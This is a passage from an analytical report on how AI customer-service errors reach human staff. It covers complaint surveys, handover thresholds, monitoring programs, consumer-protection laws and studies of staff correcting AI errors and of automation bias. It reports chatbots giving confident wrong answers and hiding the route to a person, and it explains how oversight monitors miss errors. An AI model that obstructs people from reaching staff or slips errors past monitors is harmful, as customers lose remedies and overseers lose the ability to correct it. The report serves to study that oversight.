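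| CCMC, 2020 | The household's most serious problem of the year | 72% |

TARP's distinction matters more when an AI handles first contact. The 45% complained to a cashier, a clerk or a telephone agent, who could at least have passed the complaint on. With an AI in that role, those customers would be complaining to the program that made the error, and whether a person ever heard about it would depend on how the company hands cases over to staff.

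Most of the variation in the table seems to come from how serious the problem was. People do more about their worst problem of the year than about a minor one. In 1975, they complained about 71.9% of their problems with dentures and hearing aids and 14.3% of those with cosmetics. The rate was 58.1% when both the purchase and the problem were of a kind that is usually expensive, and 31.7% when both were of a kind that is usually cheap. This may also be why *Consumer Complaint Behavior in Multiple Countries* (Goodman and Hatanaka, 2017), published under CCMC's own name, reports that consumers do not complain in most cases. It used email surveys of customers in general, with response rates of 10% to 30%.

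An AI error in a routine chat is more often a small annoyance than the customer's worst problem of the year, so 72% is probably too high for most customer service. But asking for a person in an open chat takes less trouble than driving back to a shop did in 1975. Until a company has measured its own rate, 30% to 70% is a sensible range to try in the calculation.

In the worked example, half of the customers who noticed the error asked for a person, and the capture rate was 12.9%. The rate falls to 10.8% if 31% ask and rises to 15.3% if 72% ask. Changing the share who notice makes a bigger difference. If 5% of customers notice and half of them ask, the capture rate is 8.9%. If 50% notice, as in the longer WildChat conversations, and half of them ask, it is 21.0%. A company unsure of both numbers would do better to investigate noticing first, although it is harder to measure.

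### What complaint surveys leave out

These surveys all first ask people whether they had a problem. People who had a problem without knowing it say no, and are never asked whether they complained. In the worked example, 1,000 of the 5,000 customers the AI misled noticed the error. If 72% of those 1,000 complained, even a perfectly conducted survey would report a complaint rate of 72%, although only 720 of the 5,000 misled customers, or 14.4%, had complained. The 72% excludes the 4,000 customers who didn't notice the error, so it isn't evidence that customers will catch an AI's mistakes.

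Asking customers what could have been better uncovers a few more problems. When Best and Andreasen asked this of people who had called a purchase satisfactory, about one in six mentioned a problem, sometimes only that the price was too high. This brings out complaints that people had shrugged off, but they still can't report a refund they don't know they were owed.

The same goes for surveys that ask customers to judge AI service directly. Qualtrics's *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* appears to base its comparison on consumers' own answers. Consumers in the 2025 rage survey rated AI only slightly negatively for resolving issues, according to Chain Drug Review's *Customers are angrier than ever, new survey shows*. Some of the more favorable ratings may come from people who are still relying on a wrong answer.

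The surveys also count complaints made outside the chat where the error happened. By 2025, 45% of complainants used digital channels such as email, chat or social media as their main route, and 33% used the telephone. Broetzmann and Beinhacker report that 24% posted their complaint on social media and that companies never answered 43% of those posts. A customer who writes an angry post about a chatbot has noticed the error, but the post won't lead the company to it unless someone there reads it and traces the conversation.

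### Why people who notice do not ask

Much of the reason customers don't complain is that they expect nothing to come of it. *The effects of customer service on consumer complaining behavior* found that the perceived likelihood of success was the major factor in whether dissatisfied consumers asked the seller to fix the problem, or left and told others about it. According to Sogolytics' *Analyzing the 2023 Customer Rage Survey*, the most common reason for not complaining in CCMC's 2023 survey was a belief that nothing could or would be done. Only 25% gave this reason, although Sogolytics, a survey-software vendor, writes as though it were the only one.

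Their pessimism has some basis. In 2020, 58% of complainants told CCMC that they got nothing for complaining, and in 2025, 68% described complaining as an effort. But the share of complainants who said they were completely satisfied or better rose from 32% in 2020 to 40% in 2025.

An AI that confidently states a wrong rule could further discourage customers from asking for a person. Even customers who suspect a mistake may conclude, after reading a fluent explanation of why the policy allows no refund, that a person would only repeat it. None of these surveys tested this. A company could test it cheaply by adding a line to a random sample of the AI's refusals saying that staff can check the decision. It could then compare how many customers ask for a check, and how often staff overturn the refusal, with and without the line.

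In 2025 research by Smart Money People, a review site for financial services, 42% of people had felt some frustration with a financial provider in the past year, and "only 12% say they always complain directly to the company". The 12% is the share of people who say they complain every time, not the share of frustrations that lead to a complaint. It would exclude someone who complains about nine problems out of ten.

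### Exit, voice and doing nothing

The economist Albert Hirschman described two ways a dissatisfied customer can respond. They can tell the company, which he called voice, or take their business elsewhere, which he called exit. A human tier depends on voice, because when a customer exits, the company may see that they have gone but doesn't learn which answer drove them away.

Best and Andreasen found that people took no action at all over 60.3% of the problems they noticed. In only 6.4% of cases, their sole response was to stop buying, either by switching to another brand or provider (about half of these cases) or by changing their habits to avoid that kind of purchase. So most of the people who kept quiet also stayed, at least up to the time of the interview. This contradicts the textbook that says 95% of dissatisfied customers don't complain, which also says that they "just stop buying".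 The figures are half a century old, and it is easier to change shops on a phone than it was on foot, but they are still a reason not to treat every silent customer as a lost one.

People most often switched when they could put up with the problem once and avoid it next time. Of those who did anything about a bad cosmetic, about half simply switched. Of those who acted on a bad home repair, about nine in ten complained, because hiring a different builder wouldn't fix the damage. By the same logic, a customer who gets a useless answer from the AI about opening hours will probably look elsewhere and say nothing, while one whose $900 refund has vanished can't solve the problem by leaving and is much more likely to ask for a person. The errors that reach staff through customers should therefore be the expensive and obvious ones. This is somewhat reassuring if the company cares most about large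 losses, but thousands of small errors can still go uncorrected.

### Reluctance to start with a bot

Some customers would rather skip the AI. In experiments by Kagan and colleagues, participants chose between a chatbot and a queue for a live agent. More of them chose the chatbot when it worked faster, failed less often or led to a shorter wait after a failure, but they still chose it less often than they would have if they had only wanted to minimise their expected time.

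Experiments by Kagan and colleagues mostly suggest that people avoid chatbots because of the two-stage process, not because they dislike machines. In one version, the researchers removed every mention of bots and humans, and participants still avoided the two-stage channel. They call this gatekeeper aversion, which combines a dislike of not knowing how long the service will take with a dislike of going through several stages. When they kept the process and performance equal and changed only the labels, they found no aversion to the bot. A dislike of bots did add to the effect when the waits were long, and also when research assistants played the live agents in a real chat.

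Telling participants the average total time in each channel made more of them choose the bot. Having the bot admit when it couldn't handle a request had the same effect, but only when the waits were short.

These experiments measure the choice at the start, not whether customers ask for a person after an error. Participants whose bot failed went on to a live agent automatically, so they never had to ask and could not give up. Still, the same dislikes might affect a real customer halfway through a chat, because asking for a person means accepting another stage and an unknown wait. A customer with a small problem might decide asking isn't worth it, and telling them how long the wait is could change their mind.

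Gatekeeper aversion can also produce requests for a person that have nothing to do with errors, as when a customer types "agent" before the AI has answered anything. A company should exclude these requests when counting how many customers catch mistakes.

### Customers who give up on the bot or the company

Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026. Only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a negative experience, and 87% called access to a human agent essential when a company uses generative AI in customer service.

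The 27% is what people say they would do, which may not match what they actually do. Gartner found that 49% of customers said they would have been willing to use a chatbot in their latest service interaction if the company had offered one, but only 7% had used one. Gartner analyst Eric Keller attributes the gap to past bad experiences. Another likely cause is that the question was hypothetical, so many of the willing customers may not have had a chatbot to use.

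If people behave as they told Gartner, the share of users who notice the AI's errors could fall over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of a company's 1,000 customers check what the AI says and the other 800 believe it. The AI misleads each of them once. The 200 notice, and only 27% of them, or 54, use the bot again. The other 800 all come back because they think it worked. Only 6% of the bot's 854 remaining users now check its answers, so complaints per error would drop by more than two thirds without any improvement in the AI. This is an extreme case, since real customers don't divide so neatly and some companies give them no way around the bot. Still, it shows why a fall in complaints after a launch is weak evidence that the AI is getting better.

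The evidence on customers who leave the company altogether is also mostly self-reported, and the two figures here are not about chatbots. A CCMC consultant told ABC 10News in *Group explains findings of national consumer rage study* that in 2025 over a third of people said they were taking their business away from companies that they felt didn't value them or make contact easy. TARP's old rule of thumb, on the Office of Consumer Affairs fact sheet, was that a company loses one of every five customers who have a problem.

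CCMC's loyalty figures are more useful because they separate customers who complained from those who didn't. In 1976, customers who complained and got no satisfactory answer were still 9 percentage points more loyal than those who kept quiet. Grainer and colleagues found that this had reversed in the surveys from 2003 to 2015, and by 2020 these dissatisfied complainers were 22 points less loyal than customers who kept quiet. Customers whose complaints ended well were 12 points more loyal. People who complain may have had worse problems to begin with, which could explain part of the difference. Even so, if a company encourages customers to ask for a person and that person can't fix the problem, it may be worse off than if it had left them alone.

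None of these surveys tracks what customers bought after an unresolved chatbot conversation. A company with both chat and purchase records could do so, but it would have to separate customers who knew about the error from those who didn't, because a customer who still believes a wrong answer has no reason to leave over it. The passenger who never learned about the compensation may fly with the same airline next month and be counted as a retained customer despite the AI's error.

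## How a conversation gets from the AI to a person

A customer who notices an error and wants a person usually has to ask the AI for one, and the request can fail. The worked example assumed that 80% of these requests succeed. The real share depends on how the AI handles the request and whether a staff member is free to take the case. Errors can also reach staff without a request, if the AI hands over the case itself or a monitoring program raises an alert.

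### When the customer asks

The bot first has to recognise that the customer is asking for a person. Older phone menus and chatbots look for fixed words such as "agent" or "representative", so they miss a customer who writes "this can't be right, who do I complain to?" A large language model will usually recognise this as such a request, but its developers can instruct it to try once more to help before handing the customer over.

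Letting the AI try again is sometimes reasonable. If a customer types "agent" before describing the problem, one question may be enough to settle it. But if the AI has already made an error, it will probably repeat the mistake, because it is working from the same help pages.

Some companies make the route to a person hard to find. *The AI service paradox* (Ji, 2026) describes a shopper in the Chinese city of Xuzhou who was trying to return a purchase. The chatbot kept misunderstanding her, and the button for a human agent was so faint she could barely see it. The agent she reached through it kept repeating scripted phrases. After more than an hour, she got someone on the phone, who solved the problem in a few sentences.

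*Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts a complaint from an anonymous New Yorker whose pharmacy had called to ask for information it needed to fill a prescription. To pass that information on, this person had to shout at an automated phone system for over four minutes, but would have been happy to leave a voicemail.

Small losses at each step add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bot asks two more questions before it hands over, and a tenth of customers give up at each one, leaving 81%. If a fifth of those hang up in the queue, 65% of the customers who asked for a person reach one. In the worked example, that would lower the capture rate from 12.9% to 11.9%. The drop is small because most misled customers never ask for a person, but the customers it affects all knew something was wrong and tried to get it fixed.

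The damage also depends on what the customer needs. Brinsa reports that New York City cited a 2023 Gartner survey when it proposed new rules for automated customer service. In that survey, chatbot users got 58% of returns and cancellations resolved but only 17% of billing disputes. A bot that makes it equally hard to reach a person in both cases will do more harm in billing disputes, where the customer has usually already paid.

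### When nobody is free

Companies often plan to pay for an AI that takes calls first by employing fewer staff. They can easily cut too many, because the calls left for staff tend to be longer. Suppose a call centre takes 10,000 calls a week at an average of six minutes each, or 1,000 hours in total. An AI takes over the 6,000 simplest calls, and the other 4,000 average nine minutes. If a manager cuts staff by 60% because the AI handles 60% of calls, 400 hours of staff time remain for 600 hours of calls. Some callers will then hang up, but the number of calls that staff complete will look steady and won't reveal the problem.

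In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it credited with reducing calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which represents the bank's staff, disputed this, saying that call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank cancelled the cuts and apologised. It conceded that it had not properly considered all the relevant business factors and that the jobs were not redundant.

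The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. A bot can handle 2,000 calls a week while total demand grows by more than that, so the number of calls it takes is a poor basis for deciding how many staff to keep. A company would do better to track how long customers wait after asking for a person and how many give up before reaching one. The dispute in Australia was about workload, so it doesn't show how many callers affected by an AI error failed to reach a person.

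### When the AI decides to hand over

Many systems hand a case to a person when the confidence score for the AI's answer, usually between 0 and 1, falls below a threshold the developers set. Developers can calculate the score from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, prompt the model to rate its confidence, or have it answer the same question several times and check whether the answers agree.

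The threshold determines the balance between missed errors and false alarms. Recall is the share of conversations the AI would get wrong that it hands over, and precision is the share of its handovers that it would have gotten wrong. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 conversations, 50 of which the AI would get wrong.

| Hand over if confidence is below | Conversations handed over | Errors among them | Recall | Precision |
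|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 15 | 30% | 38% |
| 0.7 | 120 | 25 | 50% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 330 | 35 | 70% | 11% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 sends staff eight more conversations for each extra error they catch, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 sends them 21 more for each. Fifteen errors still get through because the AI scored them at 0.9 or above, and the company would have to hand over many of the remaining 670 conversations to catch them.

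Confident errors get through because the score measures how settled the model is on an answer, not whether the answer is right. If a shop has cut its return period from 60 days to 30 but forgotten to update the help page, the AI will answer 60 days every time, and ten identical answers will produce a high confidence score. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) also note in *When Evidence is Sparse* that a system relying on the AI's own confidence is only as reliable as the AI's self-assessment, which can be worse in weaker models.

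The AI can also be confident in a wrong answer because its search found the wrong page. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a deployed customer-service agent that searches a list of frequently asked questions before it answers. In a sample of 309 queries, the search put the right entry in its top 50 results for 96.76% of them, but the program that ranks the results put it first for only 56.31%. Using a different language model to make the final choice changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. A model given a plausible but wrong entry can write a fluent answer from it, with little to lower its confidence.

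Fixed rules avoid this weakness because they don't depend on the AI's confidence. In the system that Wu and colleagues describe, the language model can choose to answer, ask a clarifying question or hand over the conversation, but ordinary program code limits the number of questions and enforces the handover rules. A company could use such a rule to send every disputed charge to staff. This would catch the AI's confident errors about those charges, but it would also send staff all the cases the AI would have handled correctly.

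### Tests of the handover decision

An AI under-escalates when it keeps a case that should have gone to a person, which lowers its recall. It over-escalates when it hands over a case it should have kept, which lowers its precision. A company needs both figures, because an AI that hands over every case has perfect recall even if it should have kept most of them.

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent developed at NatWest, a British bank. The agent questions customers who report a fraud, a scam or a disputed payment, and routes each case to the right team. A separate AI program checks for reasons to end the automated chat, such as a customer who wants to stop or shows signs of vulnerability, and directs that customer to another channel, such as a specialist team's phone line. The researchers tested this program with a set of trigger phrases.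 In all the main handover scenarios, it missed fewer than one in ten of the cases it should have handed over (recall above 90%), and fewer than one in ten of its handovers were unnecessary (precision above 90%).

These results are good, but they don't measure the capture rate, and the 90% is not the share of AI errors that reach a person. The two triggers that Atreya and colleagues describe depend on the customer's wishes and circumstances, not on whether the AI has made a mistake. If the agent confidently classifies a fraud case as a dispute, and the customer seems calm and carries on, neither trigger applies.

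The precision figure might not hold in live service either, because precision depends on what share of cases need a handover. Atreya and colleagues don't give that share for their test. If it was half, a program with 90% recall and 90% precision would wrongly hand over 10% of the cases that should have stayed with the AI. Among 100,000 customers, of whom 5,000 need a handover, the same program would correctly hand over 4,500 and wrongly hand over 9,500, so its precision would fall to 32%.

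The researchers tested the sorting on about 3,000 cases with simulated customers. A language model played each customer, using the transcript of an old phone call and the details of the case. With GPT-5, the agent's accuracy was 30.6% higher than that of the bank's old phone menu, and with GPT-4.1 it was 27.7% higher. When the bank's experts played the customers, the average gain was 16.0%. The rounds with experts may have used different versions of the agent, so the comparison is rough, but the agent seems to have done less well with people than with simulations.

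Simulated customers cannot show how many real ones would give up. A simulated customer will normally keep answering questions, while a real one may lose patience or be too embarrassed to say that they sent the money themselves. The simulations also came from calls in which a customer was talking to the bank, so they leave out people who never got that far. The researchers' AI grader was also weak at judging emotion. It agreed with human raters on 79% to 92% of yes-or-no ratings for matters such as factual accuracy, but on only about 60% for empathy and frustration, and frustration is one of the most common reasons to bring in a person.

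A company's escalation policy can be hard to apply even when the model understands every sentence, because it has to combine evidence from several turns. For example, a policy might require a handover after two failed attempts unless the customer has agreed to a callback. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) tests programs that enforce written policies, and includes an escalation task with 371 dialogues. Its method breaks the policy into narrow questions for a small model and uses ordinary code for the counting. Across the tests, reasoning models given the whole policy changed a substantial share of their verdicts when they judged the same case again, while the verdicts from this method hardly changed.

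Consistency matters because two customers with the same problem should get the same treatment. Mazza and Levi score the escalation task by accuracy, which doesn't distinguish missed escalations from unnecessary ones. If 20% of a company's conversations needed a person, a program that never escalated anything would be 80% accurate.

Figures from live service are also hard to interpret. In a review of production conversations, Wu and colleagues report that 89.52% of the new agent's sessions were accurate, compared with 79.00% for the system it replaced. About one session in ten was still inaccurate. They say their evaluation does not fully cover the agent's choice of action, which includes the decision to hand over, so it is unclear from these figures how many of the inaccurate sessions reached a person.

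### Programs that monitor the conversation

A separate monitoring program reads the conversation and doesn't have to rely on the AI's self-assessment. Baidya and colleagues built one that gives early warnings. After every turn, it estimates the probability that the conversation will end in failure, then either raises an alert or waits for more evidence.

The program combines estimates from two models. The first was trained on partial conversations, each labelled with how the whole conversation ended. The second has learned from complete conversations which turns best predicted the outcome, and it checks for similar turns as a new conversation unfolds. The second model is more accurate but reacts later.

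Waiting helps because the signs of failure are rare and tend to come late. Baidya and colleagues had three AI models rate every turn in failed conversations. In the customer-support conversations, only 4.7% of turns were highly relevant to the failure, and the first came, on average, 72.9% of the way through. In a 20-turn chat, that is about one turn, at around turn 15. In a set of appointment-booking dialogues, the first came later, at 83.6%.

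A company that uses the program chooses how long it should wait by setting a number α between 0 and 1. The program learns to maximise, on average:

α × (reward for a correct prediction) − (1 − α) × (cost of delay)

Raising α puts more weight on being right and less on speed, so the program tends to wait longer before sending an alert and to raise fewer false alarms. A bank might choose a low α for chats in which the AI can move money, because an alert is of little use after the transfer. A shop with thousands of small enquiries a day might choose a high α to avoid overwhelming its staff with alerts.

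With a simple alert threshold, the combined estimate had a best accuracy of 81.3% on the customer-support conversations, compared with 69.5% for the first estimate alone. Each decision cost 1,103 to 3,749 times less than asking GPT-5.2 to judge the conversation after every turn. At that price a company can afford to monitor every conversation, which it couldn't afford to do with supervisors.

The program's weakness is that it learns to predict whatever is labeled a failure in its training data. In the customer-support set, the failures were mostly unresolved problems, such as incomplete troubleshooting, an escalation that nobody followed up or a customer who gave up. If a company trains the program on its own records and counts assumed resolutions as successes, the program will learn to classify a wrong answer as a success when the customer doesn't reply.

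Better labels still wouldn't reveal errors that leave no trace in the conversation. A program can find an unpaid refund only by checking the payment system, and an answer copied from an out-of-date help page only by checking the current policy. A supervisor reading along would also miss these errors unless they checked those records.

NatWest's agent also has a filter that checks the AI's replies for invented content. Atreya and colleagues report that it was more than 95% accurate on prepared examples of good and bad replies. The filter can stop a fabricated rule before the customer sees it, but it would probably let through a real rule that the bank had withdrawn.

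### Laws on reaching a person

Lawmakers have mostly tried to help customers who want a person and can't reach one. Spain's Law 10/2025, passed in December 2025, applies to large companies and to providers of basic services such as energy, and gave them a year to adapt. They may not offer only automated customer service, and they must connect callers to a person on request. They must answer 95% of these requests within three minutes on average.

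The European Union's rules are narrower. Directive 2023/2673, which has applied since June 2026, covers financial services sold at a distance. Consumers using a firm's online tools, such as a chatbot, can request and obtain human intervention before signing a contract, and afterwards in justified cases. The EU's data protection regulation gives people a right to human intervention when a company makes a purely automated decision about them that has legal or similarly significant effects. This would normally include an automatic loan refusal, but almost certainly not a wrong answer about a shop's return period.

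China has issued its first national standard on how AI and human staff should share customer service. According to Ji, it calls for visible access to human agents and discourages companies from hiding the option in menus. It reserves standard, frequent enquiries for the AI and gives human staff priority for complex ones. It also requires the AI to pass on the full conversation history, so the customer doesn't have to start again. The standard is only recommended, but a lawyer Ji cites expects regulators and courts to use it as a benchmark.

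New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on 20 October 2026. Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, reported that it would require businesses to connect people to a human agent quickly if a chatbot could not fulfil their requests. Brinsa, in a more detailed account, describes a looser draft. A business that offers no way to reach a person would be presumed to be breaking the rule but could try to rebut the presumption. Businesses could comply by offering a single step, such as "Press 0", that puts the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, they could instead offer one of seven alternatives, including a contact form, an email address or a callback.

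The proposal would also require companies to tell customers at the start that they are not dealing with a human representative (Ashurst Perkins Coie, *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*), and to provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner" (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). Brinsa reports that it would be a deceptive practice to repeatedly and unreasonably give customers irrelevant or erroneous information. A single wrong answer would seem to fall outside that wording. Another clause would stop companies from using their reliance on technology as a defence, much as the tribunal refused to let Air Canada disclaim responsibility for its chatbot.

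The city would fine companies $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one, and they would also owe restitution to the customers they harmed. The rule would apply to any company doing business in the city. It was still a proposal on 17 November, when WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to comment before the city settled the final text. The city had scheduled a public hearing for 19 November. Sundaram reports that companies would get a transition period after the rule took effect.

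The record-keeping may be the most useful part for measuring errors. At least once a year, companies would have to count the interactions they resolved without a transfer to a person, and those involving a customer who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count would catch some failed answers included in the first. It would miss a customer who discovers after two weeks that a refund never arrived, and it might include people who came back about something else. According to Brinsa's website, Chatbots Behaving Badly, the required logs would show whether a customer reached a person or only joined a queue, but not whether that person then corrected the charge.

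Businesses object to the cost of rules like these. Testifying for the US Chamber of Commerce, Tomkowitz (2026) argued in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* that a package of AI bills before the New York City Council would impose heavy compliance burdens without matching benefits for consumers. Tomkowitz also warned that the bills' broad definitions could cover ordinary customer service technology. The bills are separate from the department's rule, and the testimony doesn't estimate the cost, but the worry about extra work is reasonable.

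A right of access to a person can increase the share of customers who ask for one and the share who reach one. The worked example gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose the right works perfectly, so that all 1,000 customers who noticed an error reach a person. Monitoring still flags a tenth of the other 4,000 errors, so 1,400 errors reach staff instead of 860. If staff still correct 75% of them, the capture rate rises from 12.9% to 21%. The other 3,600 errors never reach staff, because customers didn't notice them and monitoring didn't flag them. Telling customers that they are talking to a machine might make some of them check its answers more carefully, but that effect is untested here.

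An easy route to a person will also attract customers whose answers were correct. If another 5% of the 95,000 customers with correct answers used it, staff would receive 4,750 more of these cases along with the 540 extra errors. They would correct 405 more errors than before, or about one for every 13 extra cases. That could be well worthwhile for a bank handling fraud but not for a shop answering questions about opening hours. A company that opens the route without adding staff will save money, but the queue will grow until enough customers hang up, unless the law also limits the wait, as Spain's does.

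## How well people correct the cases that reach them

Staff must still recognise and correct the AI errors that reach them. The worked example assumed that they correct 75% of the errors they see, but they may lack the time or authority to do so, or may have given up on the customer. The most detailed evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' experiment at Taobao, published in May 2026, which compares chats started by the AI with chats handled entirely by people. It shows how well staff rescue a chat, but not what share of the AI's errors they catch, because the researchers didn't measure whether the AI's answers were right.

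### The experiment at Taobao

Alibaba ran the experiment from 15 to 31 August 2024 with 647 remote gig workers who did customer service for Taobao. It assigned them to two groups at random, by employee number. The 302 workers in one group supervised the AI in chats about standardised issues and handled the rest of their chats themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the launch, so Wang and colleagues could compare how each group's results changed.

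Across all chats, duration fell by about 3%, with no clear change in customers' ratings or in recontact within seven days. In the chats about standardised issues, duration fell by about 15% and ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. (Wang and colleagues give the 15% as 16.8%, but that is a difference in logarithms. The durations here are ordinary percentages.)

Some increase in recontact seems likely, and Wang and colleagues may understate it when they describe the effect as limited. Their main estimate for the standardised chats is an increase of 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 5.2). When they grouped the data by hour instead of by day, the increase was 2.5 points and statistically significant.

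The AI handled 11,507 chats under supervision. Wang and colleagues sorted these by how a person became involved, and matched 11,069 of them to similar chats that workers in the other group had handled alone. The table compares the AI's chats with these matches.

| How the AI's chat ended up | Chats | Duration | Recontact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated it for a technical reason | 4,879 (44.1%) | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
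| Software escalated it because of the customer's emotion | 954 (8.6%) | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The supervisor took over unprompted | 1,362 (12.3%) | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 3,874 (35.0%) | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The technical escalations mostly show that people can finish work the AI can't do. The software raised one when a customer's request moved outside what the AI could handle, so often the AI may have made no error. Staff took longer on these chats, but customers were as satisfied as if they had dealt with a person all along. The emotional escalations are probably closer to error correction, since customers tend to get frustrated when the AI has failed them, and their results were much worse.

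These comparisons rest on matching because Alibaba could randomly choose which workers had the AI, but not which customers would get angry. For each of the AI's chats, Wang and colleagues looked for one about the same type of issue, with a similar first message, customer and worker. This therefore pairs a customer who lost patience halfway through with one who started out equally calm, whether or not the second customer lost patience too. By definition, the emotional group consists of chats that went badly, so some of its poor results would appear even if staff had handled every chat perfectly.

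Selection should have the opposite effect on the chats that nobody took over, since these were presumably the easier ones. Yet customers still rated them 0.86 points lower, and because there were so many, they account for about two thirds of the overall fall in ratings. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the AI's style of communication, since these customers didn't come back more often than those who had dealt with a person. That may be right, but a customer who believed a wrong answer might not have come back within seven days either.

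### Angry customers and late handovers

Workers seem to have tried less hard with angry customers. After an emotional escalation they sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 9.9 after other kinds. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to rate the workers' messages, and it classified workers as proactive in 44% of emotional escalations and about 57% of the others. Workers showed angry customers as much empathy as they showed other customers, but asked them fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions. The researchers suggest that workers saw these chats as lost causes, and compare this to learned helplessness, the passivity of people who have come to believe their actions make no difference.

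Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Workers contributed a smaller share of the exchanges in emotional escalations (43%, against 60% to 65% in the others) mostly because the AI had already been talking for longer. They had almost as many exchanges with the customer as in other escalations (5.1 against about 5.4). The researchers also told the language model to score cautiously when a short chat contained little evidence, so a worker whose customer soon left could get a low score without having done anything wrong.

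Emotional escalations came much later in the chat than the other handovers. Judging by the averages, the AI had exchanged roughly three rounds of messages with the customer before a technical escalation, four before a supervisor stepped in unprompted, and seven before an emotional escalation. By the seventh round, a customer may have explained the problem several times.

Wang and colleagues conclude that stepping in early matters more than whether a person or the software decides to do it. Ratings fell less when supervisors stepped in unprompted than after emotional escalations, and workers put in about as much effort as they did after technical escalations. The conclusion is plausible, but supervisors may also have picked the chats they thought they could save. Alibaba could test this by having the software react to milder signs of frustration in a random half of chats, but staff would then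 also interrupt more chats that the AI would have finished without trouble.

### Specialist supervisors or mixed roles

A company could have some staff only supervise the AI. Wang and colleagues expect that these specialists would notice frustration sooner and be more willing to step in. But they would spend their days with customers the AI had annoyed, and could lose the skills that come from handling ordinary cases. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that these workers should get additional training, incentives and recognition.

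The experiment included no specialists, so the case for them is untested, but it did find a benefit from mixed roles. In the chats that workers with the AI still handled entirely themselves, ratings rose by 0.09 points, and workers switched away to other chats slightly less often. Those chats made up 94% of the total, so the small gain offset the fall of 0.41 points in the rest. If both effects stayed the same as the AI took on more work, the average rating would drop below its old level once the AI's share passed about 18%.

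According to Wang and colleagues, specialists make more sense where angry customers are common or stepping in late is expensive, and mixed roles make more sense where most of the work still needs a person. A company with mixed roles will rely more on software to detect frustration early, because its supervisors are busy with other customers. Taobao's workers had about three chats open at once.

### Customers who arrive from a failed bot

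After a bot fails a customer, the customer may not believe that the next reply comes from a person. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a field experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 chat agents at a meal subscription company. An AI suggested replies, which the agents could use or ignore. The suggestions cut the agents' response time by 22%, and customers generally finished their chats in a better mood. But when an agent answered very quickly after a chatbot had failed, customers suspected they were still talking to a bot, and slower replies improved their mood.

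This is awkward for companies that reward fast replies, and deliberate delays would tie up staff while other customers wait. An agent might do just as well by mentioning a detail from the customer's earlier messages, although the experiment didn't test that. The conversations took place between December 2020 and November 2021, before customers were used to fluent chatbots, so customers may now be harder to convince.

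*Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* reports two small effects on how often agents copied the AI's suggestions. They did so about 1.8 percentage points less often when a chatbot had just misunderstood the customer. Zhang and Narayandas couldn't tell whether the agents had lost confidence in AI or thought the customer had. Agents also copied more suggestions as the day went on, by about 2 percentage points after 40 conversations, which the researchers put down to tiredness.

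Agents may still have checked suggestions less as they copied more of them, but the experiment can't show whether they did. It counted only suggestions that agents copied word for word, and it measured customers' moods rather than whether the replies were right.

### Do reviewers recognise an AI error?

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can be severe. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

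Reported rates are much lower in experiments where people make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) had people identify something and then showed them advice from an AI. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice at a rate of 9.0%, and West Point cadets at 3.9%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct first judgment because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%.

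The 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so there was no error to catch. We therefore can't conclude that the experts caught 93% of the AI's errors. If the AI had wrongly contradicted a correct judgment 150 times (an invented figure), the experts would have deferred to it in a quarter of those cases. Using a low rate of automation bias as evidence that human review works requires knowing how many of the AI's answers were wrong.

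The experiments differ in too many ways to prove that judging before seeing the AI's answer is what protects people. The precaution is still worth taking because it is easy and gives reviewers a view of their own to compare with that answer. A company can show staff the customer's request and the order record before the AI's reply.

Expertise and having something at stake also seem to help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work. Several of the nine paid online participants to judge things they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. However, wrong suggestions still misled the radiologists, who were experts at a familiar task. Ten correct suggestions in a row may have led them to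 trust the AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. A company should therefore expect more wrong approvals if its staff must fill in a form to overrule the AI but can approve its answer with one click.

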